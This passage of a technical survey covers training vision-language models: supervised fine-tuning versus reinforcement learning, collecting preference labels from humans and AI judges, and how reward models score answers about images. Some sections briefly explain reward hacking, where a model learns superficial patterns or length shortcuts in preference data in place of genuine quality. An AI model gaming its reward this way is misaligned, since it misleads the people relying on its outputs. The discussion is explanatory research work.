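The second cause would remain even if every example were true. Sun and colleagues credit the argument to John Schulman. SFT loss is lowest when, across examples the model cannot tell apart, its answer probabilities match the answer frequencies in the training data. Suppose that the vision encoder blurs distant shop signs, but annotators can read them and always name the shop. The model cannot tell the signs apart, so it minimises its loss by naming shops in proportion to how often they appear in the data. No example contains the answer "I can't read the sign", so the model learns to guess. Adding that answer to some examples would help only if the annotators knew which signs the model could not read. Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing by penalising a wrong guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

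The form of the question is a likelier explanation for the motorcycle example than either of those causes. If almost every training question about a rider comes with a picture of one, the model can reach a low loss by answering "man" or "woman" without checking that there is a rider. Errors in LLaVA's synthetic data cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-SFT+ had better data and still invented a rider, as LLaVA did. The encoder doesn't seem to have lost the relevant detail either, because LLaVA-RLHF has the same kind of encoder and described the motorcycle as parked.

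SFT can reduce this kind of error. MMHal-Bench includes 12 questions about objects that are not in the image, and answers without hallucination are rated 3 or higher. On these questions, the 7B model averaged 0 with LLaVA's data, 2.08 with the extended data, and 1.83 after RLHF. These averages suggest that RLHF is less necessary for handling false premises than the motorcycle example implies, but 12 questions are too few to be sure.

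### Seed1.5-VL: fewer examples, refreshed repeatedly

ByteDance's team avoided examples that go beyond what Seed1.5-VL can see by having the model generate most of the answers. About 13,000 of its SFT examples came from crowdworkers. For another 30,000, the team started with 1.5 million open-source examples, grouped them by task and took a varied sample. An earlier SFT model answered each question several times. A language model discarded the answers that disagreed with the known answer, and a reward model picked the best of the rest. The team also combined simple prompts into harder ones and had people correct the model's responses.

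The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* argues that this process excludes examples beyond the model's current ability and so reduces the risk of hallucination. A model that cannot read a shop sign will often fail to name the shop, and the filter then drops the example. But lucky guesses can pass the filter. If the model guesses the right shop 30% of the time, at least one of four attempts will be correct 76% of the time, and the filter will keep a guess as a training answer.

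ByteDance's final set had about 50,000 multimodal examples, used alongside text-only data and long-reasoning examples. Other teams use far more data. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes SFT on about 190 billion tokens, with nine text examples for each multimodal one, and then on 36 billion tokens with equal numbers of each. The answers came from a stronger in-house model. These totals are a poor guide to how much SFT a VLM needs, because teams divide training into stages differently. ByteDance, for instance, moved the rest of its 1.5 million open-source examples into pretraining.

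Seed1.5-VL's long-reasoning examples began as a small, admittedly poor set, which the team made by writing a few solutions by hand and prompting the base model to imitate them. After SFT on this set and then reinforcement learning, the improved model attempted a new batch of hard questions. The team kept its correct answers, filtered out those with endless repetition or overlong reasoning, and added the rest to the data for the next round of SFT. They ran four rounds and report consistent improvements, with a stronger cold start leading to a stronger final model. Each round also introduced new questions, so the improvements cannot be attributed entirely to the refreshed SFT data.

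In *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025) put SFT after reinforcement learning to protect general abilities. They used GPT-4o to rate generated answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on just 1,520 of the best. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, rose from 27.4 to 30.0, but its accuracy on unfamiliar maths questions fell from 78.4% to 73.7%.

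### SFT and reinforcement learning as alternatives

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with PPO on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In one task, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. In the other, it follows directions through street photographs. After an initial round of SFT, the researchers trained one copy of the model with more SFT and another with PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. They then tested both copies on changed versions of the tasks.

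| What changed between training and test | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12, 13 instead of 10 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| "Left" and "right" replace compass directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards replace black cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities replace New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The second row counts correct single steps, and the others count completed tasks. PPO improved every result, while further SFT lowered every one. Some of these differences are less reliable than others. The figures in the last row match 3, 2 and 14 successes on 18 routes, so the drop after SFT there may reflect a single route.

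When the cards were shown as images, more SFT also made the model worse at recognising them, while PPO made it better. Chu and colleagues suspect the cause is the SFT loss, which weights every token equally. If an answer has 4 tokens for naming the cards and 96 for the arithmetic, recognition makes up only 4% of the tokens, even though misreading one card makes the whole answer wrong. A reward for the final result does not weight recognition and arithmetic by their token counts.

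Deng and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with either SFT or GRPO, using 3,000 examples for each task. On unfamiliar maths questions about counting objects, the GRPO model scored 74.1% and the SFT model 30.8%. On locating objects in unfamiliar images, the GRPO model scored 64.2% and the SFT model 52.3%. It is unclear whether SFT made the model worse at the maths questions, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 40.8% in one place and 17.8% in another. The comparison was also uneven, because the learning rate for GRPO was 20 times the rate for SFT.

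*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of the generalisation gap between RL and SFT in VLMs to data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers sometimes matches or beats RL, particularly in small models.

### SFT before reinforcement learning

Comparing SFT and reinforcement learning as alternatives does not show whether a team that plans to use reinforcement learning should run SFT first. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT on the text-only version of their card game, every run failed. The Llama model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program could not extract an answer to reward.

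Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They built a dataset of 126,000 worked solutions to questions about images, plus 25,000 harder questions for GRPO. SFT alone cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on six maths benchmarks from 31.8 to 21.6 with 25,000 examples, and to 12.7 with all 126,000. Without this extra SFT, GRPO raised the score to 35.4. GRPO also helped both 7B instruction-tuned models, but not the 2B model. Running SFT on 25,000 examples before GRPO led to much lower final scores than GRPO alone, and even 5,000 examples lowered them.

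Newer experiments also have mixed results. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports that SFT on long reasoning about videos lowered Qwen2.5-VL's scores and that GRPO recovered little of the loss. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) found that SFT helped its 3B model, ReVISE, which has to reason, call tools, use their results and correct itself when the evidence conflicts.

| Model and test | Reinforcement learning only | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
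|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, six maths benchmarks | 32.5 | – | 19.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Base, six maths benchmarks | 30.7 | – | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, mean of three benchmarks | 64.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| ReVISE-3B, CountBench | 72.0 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| ReVISE-3B, CVBench | 75.3 | 77.9 | 83.8 |

### Why the results conflict

Chu and colleagues' Llama model could not produce a readable answer at the start, so reinforcement learning had no readable answers to reward. The Qwen models could already produce them. Chen and colleagues put the required format in the prompt, and the models learned to follow it by trial and error, including the base version, which had no instruction tuning. In most of the experiments described as having "no SFT", the starting model had been through general instruction tuning and lacked only the extra round on worked solutions. The general tuning seems to have helped,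 since after GRPO alone the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B scored 32.5 and the base version 30.7. Adding the extra round lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by 12.7 points and the base model's by 5.0.

The quality of the examples probably explains much of that damage. Chen and colleagues' worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that received captions in place of the images. LLaVA's synthetic dialogues had the same weakness two years earlier. A second model checked DeepSeek-R1's solutions against the known answers, but a correct final answer does not guarantee that every step fits the picture. *VideoAuto-R1* also attributes such damage to poor reasoning examples. Solutions in another model's style are also unlikely under the VLM's own probabilities, so they change its weights most during SFT. Seed1.5-VL's refreshed examples were the model's own correct answers, which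 should change it much less. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that SFT on these examples is harmful, but not that SFT is incompatible with GRPO for multimodal reasoning, as they conclude.

The benefit of SFT also depends on the task. A model that can already answer maths questions has little to gain from imitating someone else's solutions, but a model that has to follow an unfamiliar procedure may rarely complete it by chance. *ImagineAgent* (2026) describes a VLM that learns to use image tools while identifying what people are doing with objects. With reinforcement learning alone, the model called the tools less and less, so the team added an SFT stage first. *VepAgent* (2026) reports the same for predicting events in videos, but in nearly identical words, so I would not count it as independent confirmation. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision* also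 reports little benefit from GRPO without SFT in hateful meme detection, because the model had to learn the output format and the task at once.

Most of these results fit the rule in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT is essential when the model does not know the task or cannot produce enough good answers, but may weaken generalisation. However, the rewards in these experiments came mostly from checkable answers. The closest evidence for training on human preferences is still Sun and colleagues' ablation, in which the better SFT data also led to a better model after RLHF.

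### A better SFT score can mean a worse starting point

A high score after SFT does not guarantee a high score after reinforcement learning. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model that had been through SFT on 10,000 examples began GRPO with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with about 0.05 for the model without SFT. By the end, the SFT model had reached about 0.35 and the other about 0.5. SFT seems to have left the model less able to find better answers. In an extreme case, Chu and colleagues started PPO from a checkpoint with too much SFT. The model kept applying the card values from training regardless of the new rules, and PPO could not correct this.

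The problem also occurs in robot training, in a milder form. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways to use recorded demonstrations with PPO, in models that turn images and instructions into movements. Starting PPO from an SFT checkpoint gave better results than PPO alone, but progress was slow, and after a million steps it was still behind two methods that used the supervised data to guide PPO during training. The gap was widest when the test required different movements.

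*PriFT* (2026) offers a possible explanation from text-only models. It compares several forms of SFT, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. One variant, DFT, which reweights the training examples during training, produced a stronger checkpoint than ordinary SFT but gained less from reinforcement learning. The shortfall was clearest in how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. DFT had apparently concentrated the model's probability on a narrower set of solutions, leaving fewer alternatives to discover during reinforcement learning. A team choosing between SFT checkpoints should therefore sample many answers to each question and measure how often at least one is correct, as well as single-answer accuracy.

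## Collecting preferences about answers to images

Each entry in a preference dataset has an image $I$, a question $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label for the better answer. The label doesn't record why the annotator preferred that answer, so the reward model has to learn the reasons from thousands of such choices. These reasons depend largely on the instructions that the annotators followed.

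One answer about an image can be better than another in at least two ways, helpfulness and faithfulness. A helpful answer gives the user what they asked for, in useful detail, while a faithful answer contains only statements that the image supports. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict, a photograph of a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". LLaVA-SFT+ answered that the photo was taken at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF placed it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, which Sun and colleagues present as the more helpful answer. It is more informative, but Houston has more than one airport, and the slogan doesn't show which one this is.

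### How the annotation rule can flip a label

Suppose that annotators score each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and faithfulness, $f$. A faithfulness-first rule prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ if

$$f_1 > f_2, \quad \text{or} \quad f_1 = f_2 \ \text{and} \ h_1 > h_2$$

A helpfulness-first rule swaps $h$ and $f$. The table applies both rules to the question about the motorcycle rider's gender. The scores are invented, and helpfulness here means how directly the answer addresses the question as asked.

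| Answer | $h$ | $f$ | Helpfulness-first rank | Faithfulness-first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rider is a woman | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The rider's gender is unclear; the motorcycle is parked | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Nobody is riding the motorcycle | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Changing the rule reverses the annotator's label for the first and third answers, even though the image, the answers and the scores stay the same. A reward model trained on helpfulness-first labels would learn to reward answers that mention riders who aren't in the photograph, even if it could recognise everything in the photograph perfectly.

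Arguably, a false answer helps nobody, so no careful annotator would give "a woman" a 4. It is reasonable to make faithfulness part of the definition of helpfulness in this way, but the instructions need to include it. Otherwise only some annotators will consider faithfulness when they rate helpfulness.

Teams still choose different rules. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) describes a system of AI judges instructed to treat human preference as the main target and not to "reduce the task to literal visual fact-checking". The judges may prefer reasonable inferences that the image does not contradict, but must not reward invented objects. The Houston answer might well win under these instructions but lose under a rule that strictly puts faithfulness first.

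### Three protocols for human annotators

Sun and colleagues prioritised faithfulness to the image when collecting preferences. Crowdworkers saw an image, a conversation and two possible replies, and chose the reply with fewer hallucinations. They were asked which reply was more helpful or less incorrect only if they marked a tie. The SFT model generated the replies, so the comparisons covered mistakes it makes. The team collected 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000.

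This protocol is inexpensive and sets a clear priority, but counting hallucinations favours short replies, which have fewer opportunities for error. It also combines the answers to both questions into a single label, so the reward model's training data doesn't show whether a reply was preferred for its honesty or its helpfulness. Sun and colleagues suggest a separate reward model for honesty as a next step.

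For MM-RLHF, Zhang, Yu and colleagues collected much more information about each answer. They started with 10 million examples, grouped them by image similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions, including some 4,200 about videos and 2,000 about safety. Three or four large VLMs answered each question. Over two months, more than 50 annotators, supported by eight researchers, scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, noted their reasons, and ranked the answers to each question. Ranking four answers gives up to six pairs, and the dataset has more than 120,000 pairs in total.

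Ties would normally produce no training pair, so the annotators added a correct answer when all the answers were equally bad and a flawed one when all were equally good. In the motorcycle example, "a man" and "a woman" are equally wrong, so an annotator adds "nobody is riding the motorcycle", which forms a useful pair with each of them.

Under MM-RLHF's guidelines, annotators weigh all the criteria together in the final ranking, with no fixed order of priority. Two annotators could therefore agree on every score and still rank the answers differently. Because the dataset keeps the separate scores, another team could use them to build labels that put faithfulness first, without collecting new annotations. However, the scores overlap somewhat, because the highest faithfulness level requires "useful additional details", so an accurate but brief answer cannot reach it.

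One part of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper gives the average time to annotate a question with long answers as over eight minutes, and another gives it as six. At those rates, the 9,575 long image questions alone would take between about 960 and 1,280 hours. The paper does not give a price, but Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, paid professional annotators $85 an hour. At that rate, eight minutes would cost about $11, compared with 30 cents for one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons.

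ByteDance's annotators for Seed1.5-VL compared several answers on a five-level scale. The company's best internal models wrote the answers, and the team filtered out near-duplicates and balanced the lengths before annotation. Annotators also marked problems such as hallucinations, explained them, and picked the answer that would need the least editing to correct or improve. To save time, the team had its latest reward models rank the answers first, and annotators started from that ranking.

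ByteDance's team says this pre-ranking makes labels more consistent and objective and speeds up annotation. But the labels could also be more consistent because annotators accept the suggested order. If the reward model misorders 20% of pairs and annotators fail to correct a quarter of those mistakes, 5% of the new labels repeat its errors, and the next reward model learns from them. A team could measure this by having annotators label some pairs without seeing the suggested order.

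### Correcting only the wrong words

Long answers are hard to compare as wholes. One description may get the number of people right and the clock wrong, while another does the reverse. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, describe the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what people care about, such as a correct object. $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with preferred answers, such as a frequently used word, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. A label for the whole answer does not separate the three. A model may need many examples to learn $Y_p$, or may learn $Y_s$ instead, which leads to reward hacking.

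Yu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong parts of an answer. The original and the corrected version form a preference pair. For example, an annotator might change "the motorcycle is at the side of the road and a woman is riding it" to "the motorcycle is at the side of the road and nobody is riding it". If the corrected answer $y_w$ and the original $y_l$ share their first $k$ tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel when training compares the two probabilities:

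$$\log \pi(y_w \mid I,x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid I,x) = \sum_{t>k} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid I,x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t>k} \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid I,x,y_{l,<t})$$

The original and corrected answers first differ exactly where the model went wrong. The words after the correction are mostly the same in both, although their probabilities may change because the text before them has changed. When two answers are written independently, almost nothing cancels in the comparison between them, so every difference in wording affects the training.

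Correcting an answer also gives more information than an overall verdict, because it shows where the errors are. Yu and colleagues had annotators correct the answers that a VLM called Muffin gave to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Wrong objects made up 41% of the corrections, wrong positions 20% and wrong numbers 17%.

Yu and colleagues then trained Muffin on the corrections with a variant of DPO that gives corrected tokens extra weight. Human evaluators marked hallucinations in its answers to 146 questions. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of hallucination.

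| Training of Muffin | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the steps below | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on VQA-v2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| The same, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| The same, then corrections with extra weight | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on VQA-v2 produced half of the total improvement. The corrections produced all of the improvement on objects, while the extra weight changed the total by only about three answers.

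Muffin hallucinated about as often after training on only 200 corrected answers as it did after training on 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. The form of the label may not be the only reason, because the corrections dealt with Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons concerned answers from LLaVA-SFT+.

As in SFT, an annotator who sees more in the image than the model does may add a detail that the model can only guess. Correcting hallucinations also doesn't add useful information that the answer left out. After the full training, Muffin's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation, but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning.

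### Labels from AI models

AI models can label far more answers than a team could afford to have people label. For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 82,400 instructions and had at least four models from a pool of 12 answer each one. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, and explained its ratings. Pairing answers to the same instruction, and treating the one with the higher average rating as preferred, produced 399,000 pairs. At the reported $0.004 per instruction, the labels cost about $330, or less than a tenth of a cent per pair.

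On 200 random pairs, GPT-4V's labels agreed with human judgement 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Li, Xie and colleagues also tested two simpler substitutes for the labels: always preferring the longest answer and always preferring GPT-4V's own answer. Training on either substitute lowered the model's score on the perception part of the MME benchmark, while training on the real labels raised it. The labels must therefore reflect more than a preference for long answers or for GPT-4V's style.

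AI labels also had the advantage of breadth. Li, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on either 1,400 of their own AI-labelled pairs or the 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V. The human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered the MM-Vet score. The AI-labelled pairs raised the MM-Vet score and left MMHal-Bench about the same. Each dataset improved roughly what its annotators had looked for, so the experiment does not show that AI labels are better than human ones in general.

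There are good reasons to be cautious about GPT-4V's judgements, the first being that it can misread images. When Yu and colleagues had people check its answers, 45.9% contained a hallucination, though many of the questions came from a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. A judge that misreads an image can prefer the answer that makes the same mistake. GPT-4V also rated its own answers, giving them an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next highest-rated model. Its answers may well have been better, but its own ratings can't establish that.

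Averaging the scores is also a problem, because helpfulness can make up for errors. With equal ethics scores, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness beats one rated 3 and 4. Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that an answer's helpfulness influenced GPT-4V's faithfulness rating, since the two scores had similar distributions. They also warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers.

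Zhang, Yu and colleagues defend human labels with examples of faulty questions. One geometry problem asks for the length of a side but does not give enough information to calculate it. Two models attempted it anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as annotator, ranked one of the wrong answers first. The human annotators noticed that the problem had no solution. When a question was about a detail missing from the image, GPT-4o also tended to choose the answer that fitted its own reading.

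A team can label its data with an open model instead of a commercial one. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of RLAIF-V, in which Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B ranks the answers. Using an open model lowers the cost further and makes the labels easier to reproduce, but the labels still inherit that model's limitations.

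### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Another approach is to create the worse answer on purpose. In POVID, GPT-4V adds hallucinations to a good answer. If the original answer is correct, nobody has to judge which of the two is better, and a team can produce as many examples as it likes of a particular error, such as a wrong colour or an extra object. HA-DPO instead uses GPT-4 to find and correct hallucinations in existing descriptions.

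Editing leaves patterns that a reward model can learn instead of checking the image. For example, if the edits always add an object, the flawed answer is always longer, and the model can pick the right answer by choosing the shorter one. ByteDance's team avoided deliberate errors for most of its synthetic data because reward models tend to learn such patterns. Human edits, including RLHF-V's corrections and the answers that MM-RLHF's annotators wrote to break ties, can leave them too. One way to check is to train a classifier on the pairs without the images. If it reliably picks the preferred answer when the wording alone should not reveal it, the data contains a shortcut.

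Results with edited pairs are mixed. Li, Xie and colleagues tested the released POVID and HA-DPO models, which both started from LLaVA-1.5. POVID raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.42 to 2.69, while HA-DPO lowered it to 2.24. Both lowered the MME perception score, POVID by much more. These tests don't show whether editing traces were responsible.

The model's own failures are a safer source of bad answers. ByteDance's team sampled several answers to questions with known solutions and had VLMs check them. The team ranked correct answers in the required format highest, then wrong answers in the required format, then wrong answers in the wrong format. Zang and colleagues used programs to check maths answers. For general questions, they paired the existing SFT answer with a model answer that GPT-4o judged to be worse. They also removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer, so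 that the reward model would not learn to equate length with quality. But if the preferred answer always comes from the SFT data, the reward model can still identify it by its style.

### How closely AI labels match human labels

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers with expert labels. The best judges at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the expert-preferred answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

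Later judges did better on harder material. In the reasoning part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the preferred answer is correct, and three annotators agreed that its reasoning has no major errors. The other answer is either wrong or reaches the right result through reasoning that all three rejected. Some answers include images as well as text, so the table also shows results for text-only pairs.

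| Judge | All reasoning pairs | Text only, one answer wrong | Text only, both answers right but one badly reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 80.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 82.5% | 75.5% |

GPT-4o was barely better than chance, which casts doubt on its labels for difficult visual reasoning. The two strongest judges were right at least about three-quarters of the time on text-only pairs, but they were biased towards answers that contained images. When only one answer had an image, GPT-5 was right 88% of the time if that answer was the better one, but only 39% of the time if the answer without an image was better.

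Hu and colleagues report human agreement above 90%, but that figure may not hold for ordinary comparisons. In the benchmark's other three tasks, which involve generated images, the team removed about half of the pairs, including those with strong disagreement or no clear winner. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025), annotators agreed 98.3% of the time when both named a clear winner, but much less often when other verdicts counted too. Li, Xie and colleagues' 76% comes from a random sample and is probably closer to what a labelling project should expect.

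Repeating the judgement does not help much. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine judgements from the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, with its average accuracy across all four tasks rising from 71.3% to 72.5%. If its errors had been independent, nine votes would have raised its accuracy to about 92%, but it mostly repeated the same mistakes. A reward model trained on such labels would learn these mistakes as if they were preferences.

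Small visual errors may also cause judges more trouble than long answers do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that models struggle especially with long replies, but in their test GPT-4o matched the human choice 95% of the time on long answers and only 56% on short ones. These figures are rough because the test has only 170 samples in total, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). Still, a short answer may depend on a single number or word in the image, and a judge that misreads it then has no other evidence to use. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was weak on visual material when it scored work produced by AI agents. Its scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.79 on text and −0.26 on visual work, with only 24 items of each.

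Agreement figures from different papers are hard to compare. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reports that on VL-RewardBench, another set of labelled pairs, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 79.9% of the time when it scored each answer separately, compared with 65.4% under the benchmark's published procedure. Overlap with training data can also inflate the results. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs also appear in RLAIF-V's training data. On those pairs, models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80%, while models not trained on it scored 60–64%. On the other 921 pairs, the RLAIF-V models did no better than the others.

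## How a reward model scores answers about images

Preference pairs only rank answers against each other, but PPO needs a score for every answer the policy writes, including answers nobody has compared. A reward model provides that score, and the standard way to train it uses a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every competitor has a hidden strength and wins in proportion to it. Let $r(I, x, y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ to question $x$ about image $I$, and let $e^{r}$ be the answer's strength. The probability that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ is then

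$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, x) = \frac{e^{r(I,x,y_w)}}{e^{r(I,x,y_w)} + e^{r(I,x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)$$

Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability over the preference data $D$:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,\,x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

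The only difference from the loss for text models is the extra input $I$.

In the parked motorcycle example, an untrained reward model might give 0.4 to "nobody is riding it", which the annotator preferred, and 1.2 to "the rider is a woman". Then $\Delta$ is −0.8, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - 1 = -0.69$, so training pushes the true answer's score up and the false answer's score down equally. When $\Delta$ reaches 2, the probability is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the slope is only −0.12, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

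The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. A score of 3 for an answer about a chart therefore may not mean the same as a 3 for an answer about a holiday photo, and Zang and colleagues found that average scores differed between kinds of task. Any part of the score that depends only on the image also cancels out. The model can use the image to lower the loss only by learning how well each answer fits it, which is considerably harder than learning that annotators tend to reject certain phrases.

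### Turning a VLM into a scorer

A VLM normally ends in a layer that converts a hidden vector $h$ into one number for each token in its vocabulary. To make a scorer, a team replaces that layer with a single row of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$r(I, x, y) = w^\top h + b$$

If $h$ has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the old layer has about 131 million weights and the new one has 4,097 parameters. The rest of the network keeps its weights. The image passes through the vision encoder and connector as before, followed by the question and the complete answer. The model then outputs a score where it would otherwise predict another token.

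Sun and colleagues computed the score from the last token's hidden vector, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that depends on the whole answer. Zang and colleagues used the average of all the tokens' hidden vectors.

This plain scalar model takes little compute, since each answer needs only one pass through the network. Zhang, Yu and colleagues object that it gives a score without an explanation, and that its training doesn't use the reasons annotators write down. *MSRL* (2026) calls such models discriminative and contrasts them with generative reward models, which generate their judgements as text. Several of the more elaborate designs combine the two.

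### Giving the model facts about the image

Sun and colleagues kept the scalar head and changed the input. Their fact-augmented reward model receives the image, then text about the image, then the question and the answer. For photographs from COCO, a large collection with human-written captions, the text is five captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, it is three explanations of the correct answer. The model trains on the same preference pairs with these facts added, and it also receives the facts when it scores answers during PPO.

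A reward model given a caption such as "a motorcycle parked beside a road" can reject the answer "the rider is a woman" by comparing two pieces of text. This is much easier than detecting from 576 visual tokens that there is no rider, and it requires no new preference labels.

Someone must describe every image used in PPO before the reward model can be given captions, and the captions help it catch errors only in details they mention. Five captions of a street may well leave out the colour of a hydrant's cap. A reward model that relies heavily on captions could even mark down a true detail because no caption confirms it. The policy's MMHal-Bench score rose in the run that gave the reward model captions, but that run also added length and correctness penalties, which may account for some of the gain.

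### Writing a critique and then scoring

The reward model that Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained on MM-RLHF has to produce its own description of what is right and wrong with an answer. They kept the original output layer of LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which writes a critique $c$, and added a scalar head that scores the answer with the critique in view. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid I, x, y, c_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w,c_w) - r(I,x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

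The left-hand loss is the ordinary SFT loss on critiques, and the right-hand loss is the pairwise loss with critiques $c_w$ and $c_l$ added to the input. The annotators' notes were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them into the critiques, under instructions to add nothing new. The scoring head is trained with these prepared critiques, but in use it receives critiques the model has written itself, which will sometimes be worse than any in the training data.

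Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the parts of this design on 170 pairs held out from their dataset. The reported fractions imply that these pairs came from 46 samples, each with several ranked answers.

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Samples with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training | 74% | 50% |
| Scalar head, no critique | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques trained on annotators' notes | 79% | 57% |
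| Critiques trained on expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Human critiques supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The gain from the annotators' notes is 5 points in the paper's text but 7 in its table, or about three of the 46 samples either way. There may be no gain, because the scalar model's results by category add up to 26 correct samples, or 57%, instead of the 50% reported. The gain from expanded notes is better supported, though 46 samples are still very few.

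The last row is best read as an upper bound, because a human critique often reveals the verdict. Outside the safety category, the scoring head got 39 of 40 samples completely right with human critiques and 30 with the model's own, so most of its errors with the model's critiques came from critiques that were wrong or incomplete. In the safety category, it got one of six samples right with either kind of critique.

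Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores made the model slightly worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute this to occasional bad critiques, which skewed otherwise good averages.

### Comparing two answers in both orders

The reward model for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL is an instruction-tuned VLM with no scalar head. It receives the image, the question and two answers, and outputs a token naming the better answer. The model's probability for that token serves as the reward. ByteDance's team found this more robust than a Bradley–Terry model, and attributed the improvement to directly comparing the answers and using token probabilities.

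VLMs can favour an answer because of its position, so the team computes the probabilities with the answers in both orders. Suppose "nobody is riding it" gets a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. In a single run, it would either win clearly or lose, depending on the order. Averaging the two runs, which is the simplest way to combine them, gives 0.6, a modest preference.

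A model given both answers can identify where they differ, such as whether there is a rider, and concentrate on that part of the image. But it cannot score an answer on its own, so during PPO ByteDance's team supplied a reference answer for comparison, either the known correct answer or the best of several answers from the SFT model. Ranking answers also takes more computation. Comparing eight answers in pairs, with each pair run in both orders, takes 56 runs, while a scalar model needs eight. The results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot happen when each answer has a single score.

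### Training the judge to reason

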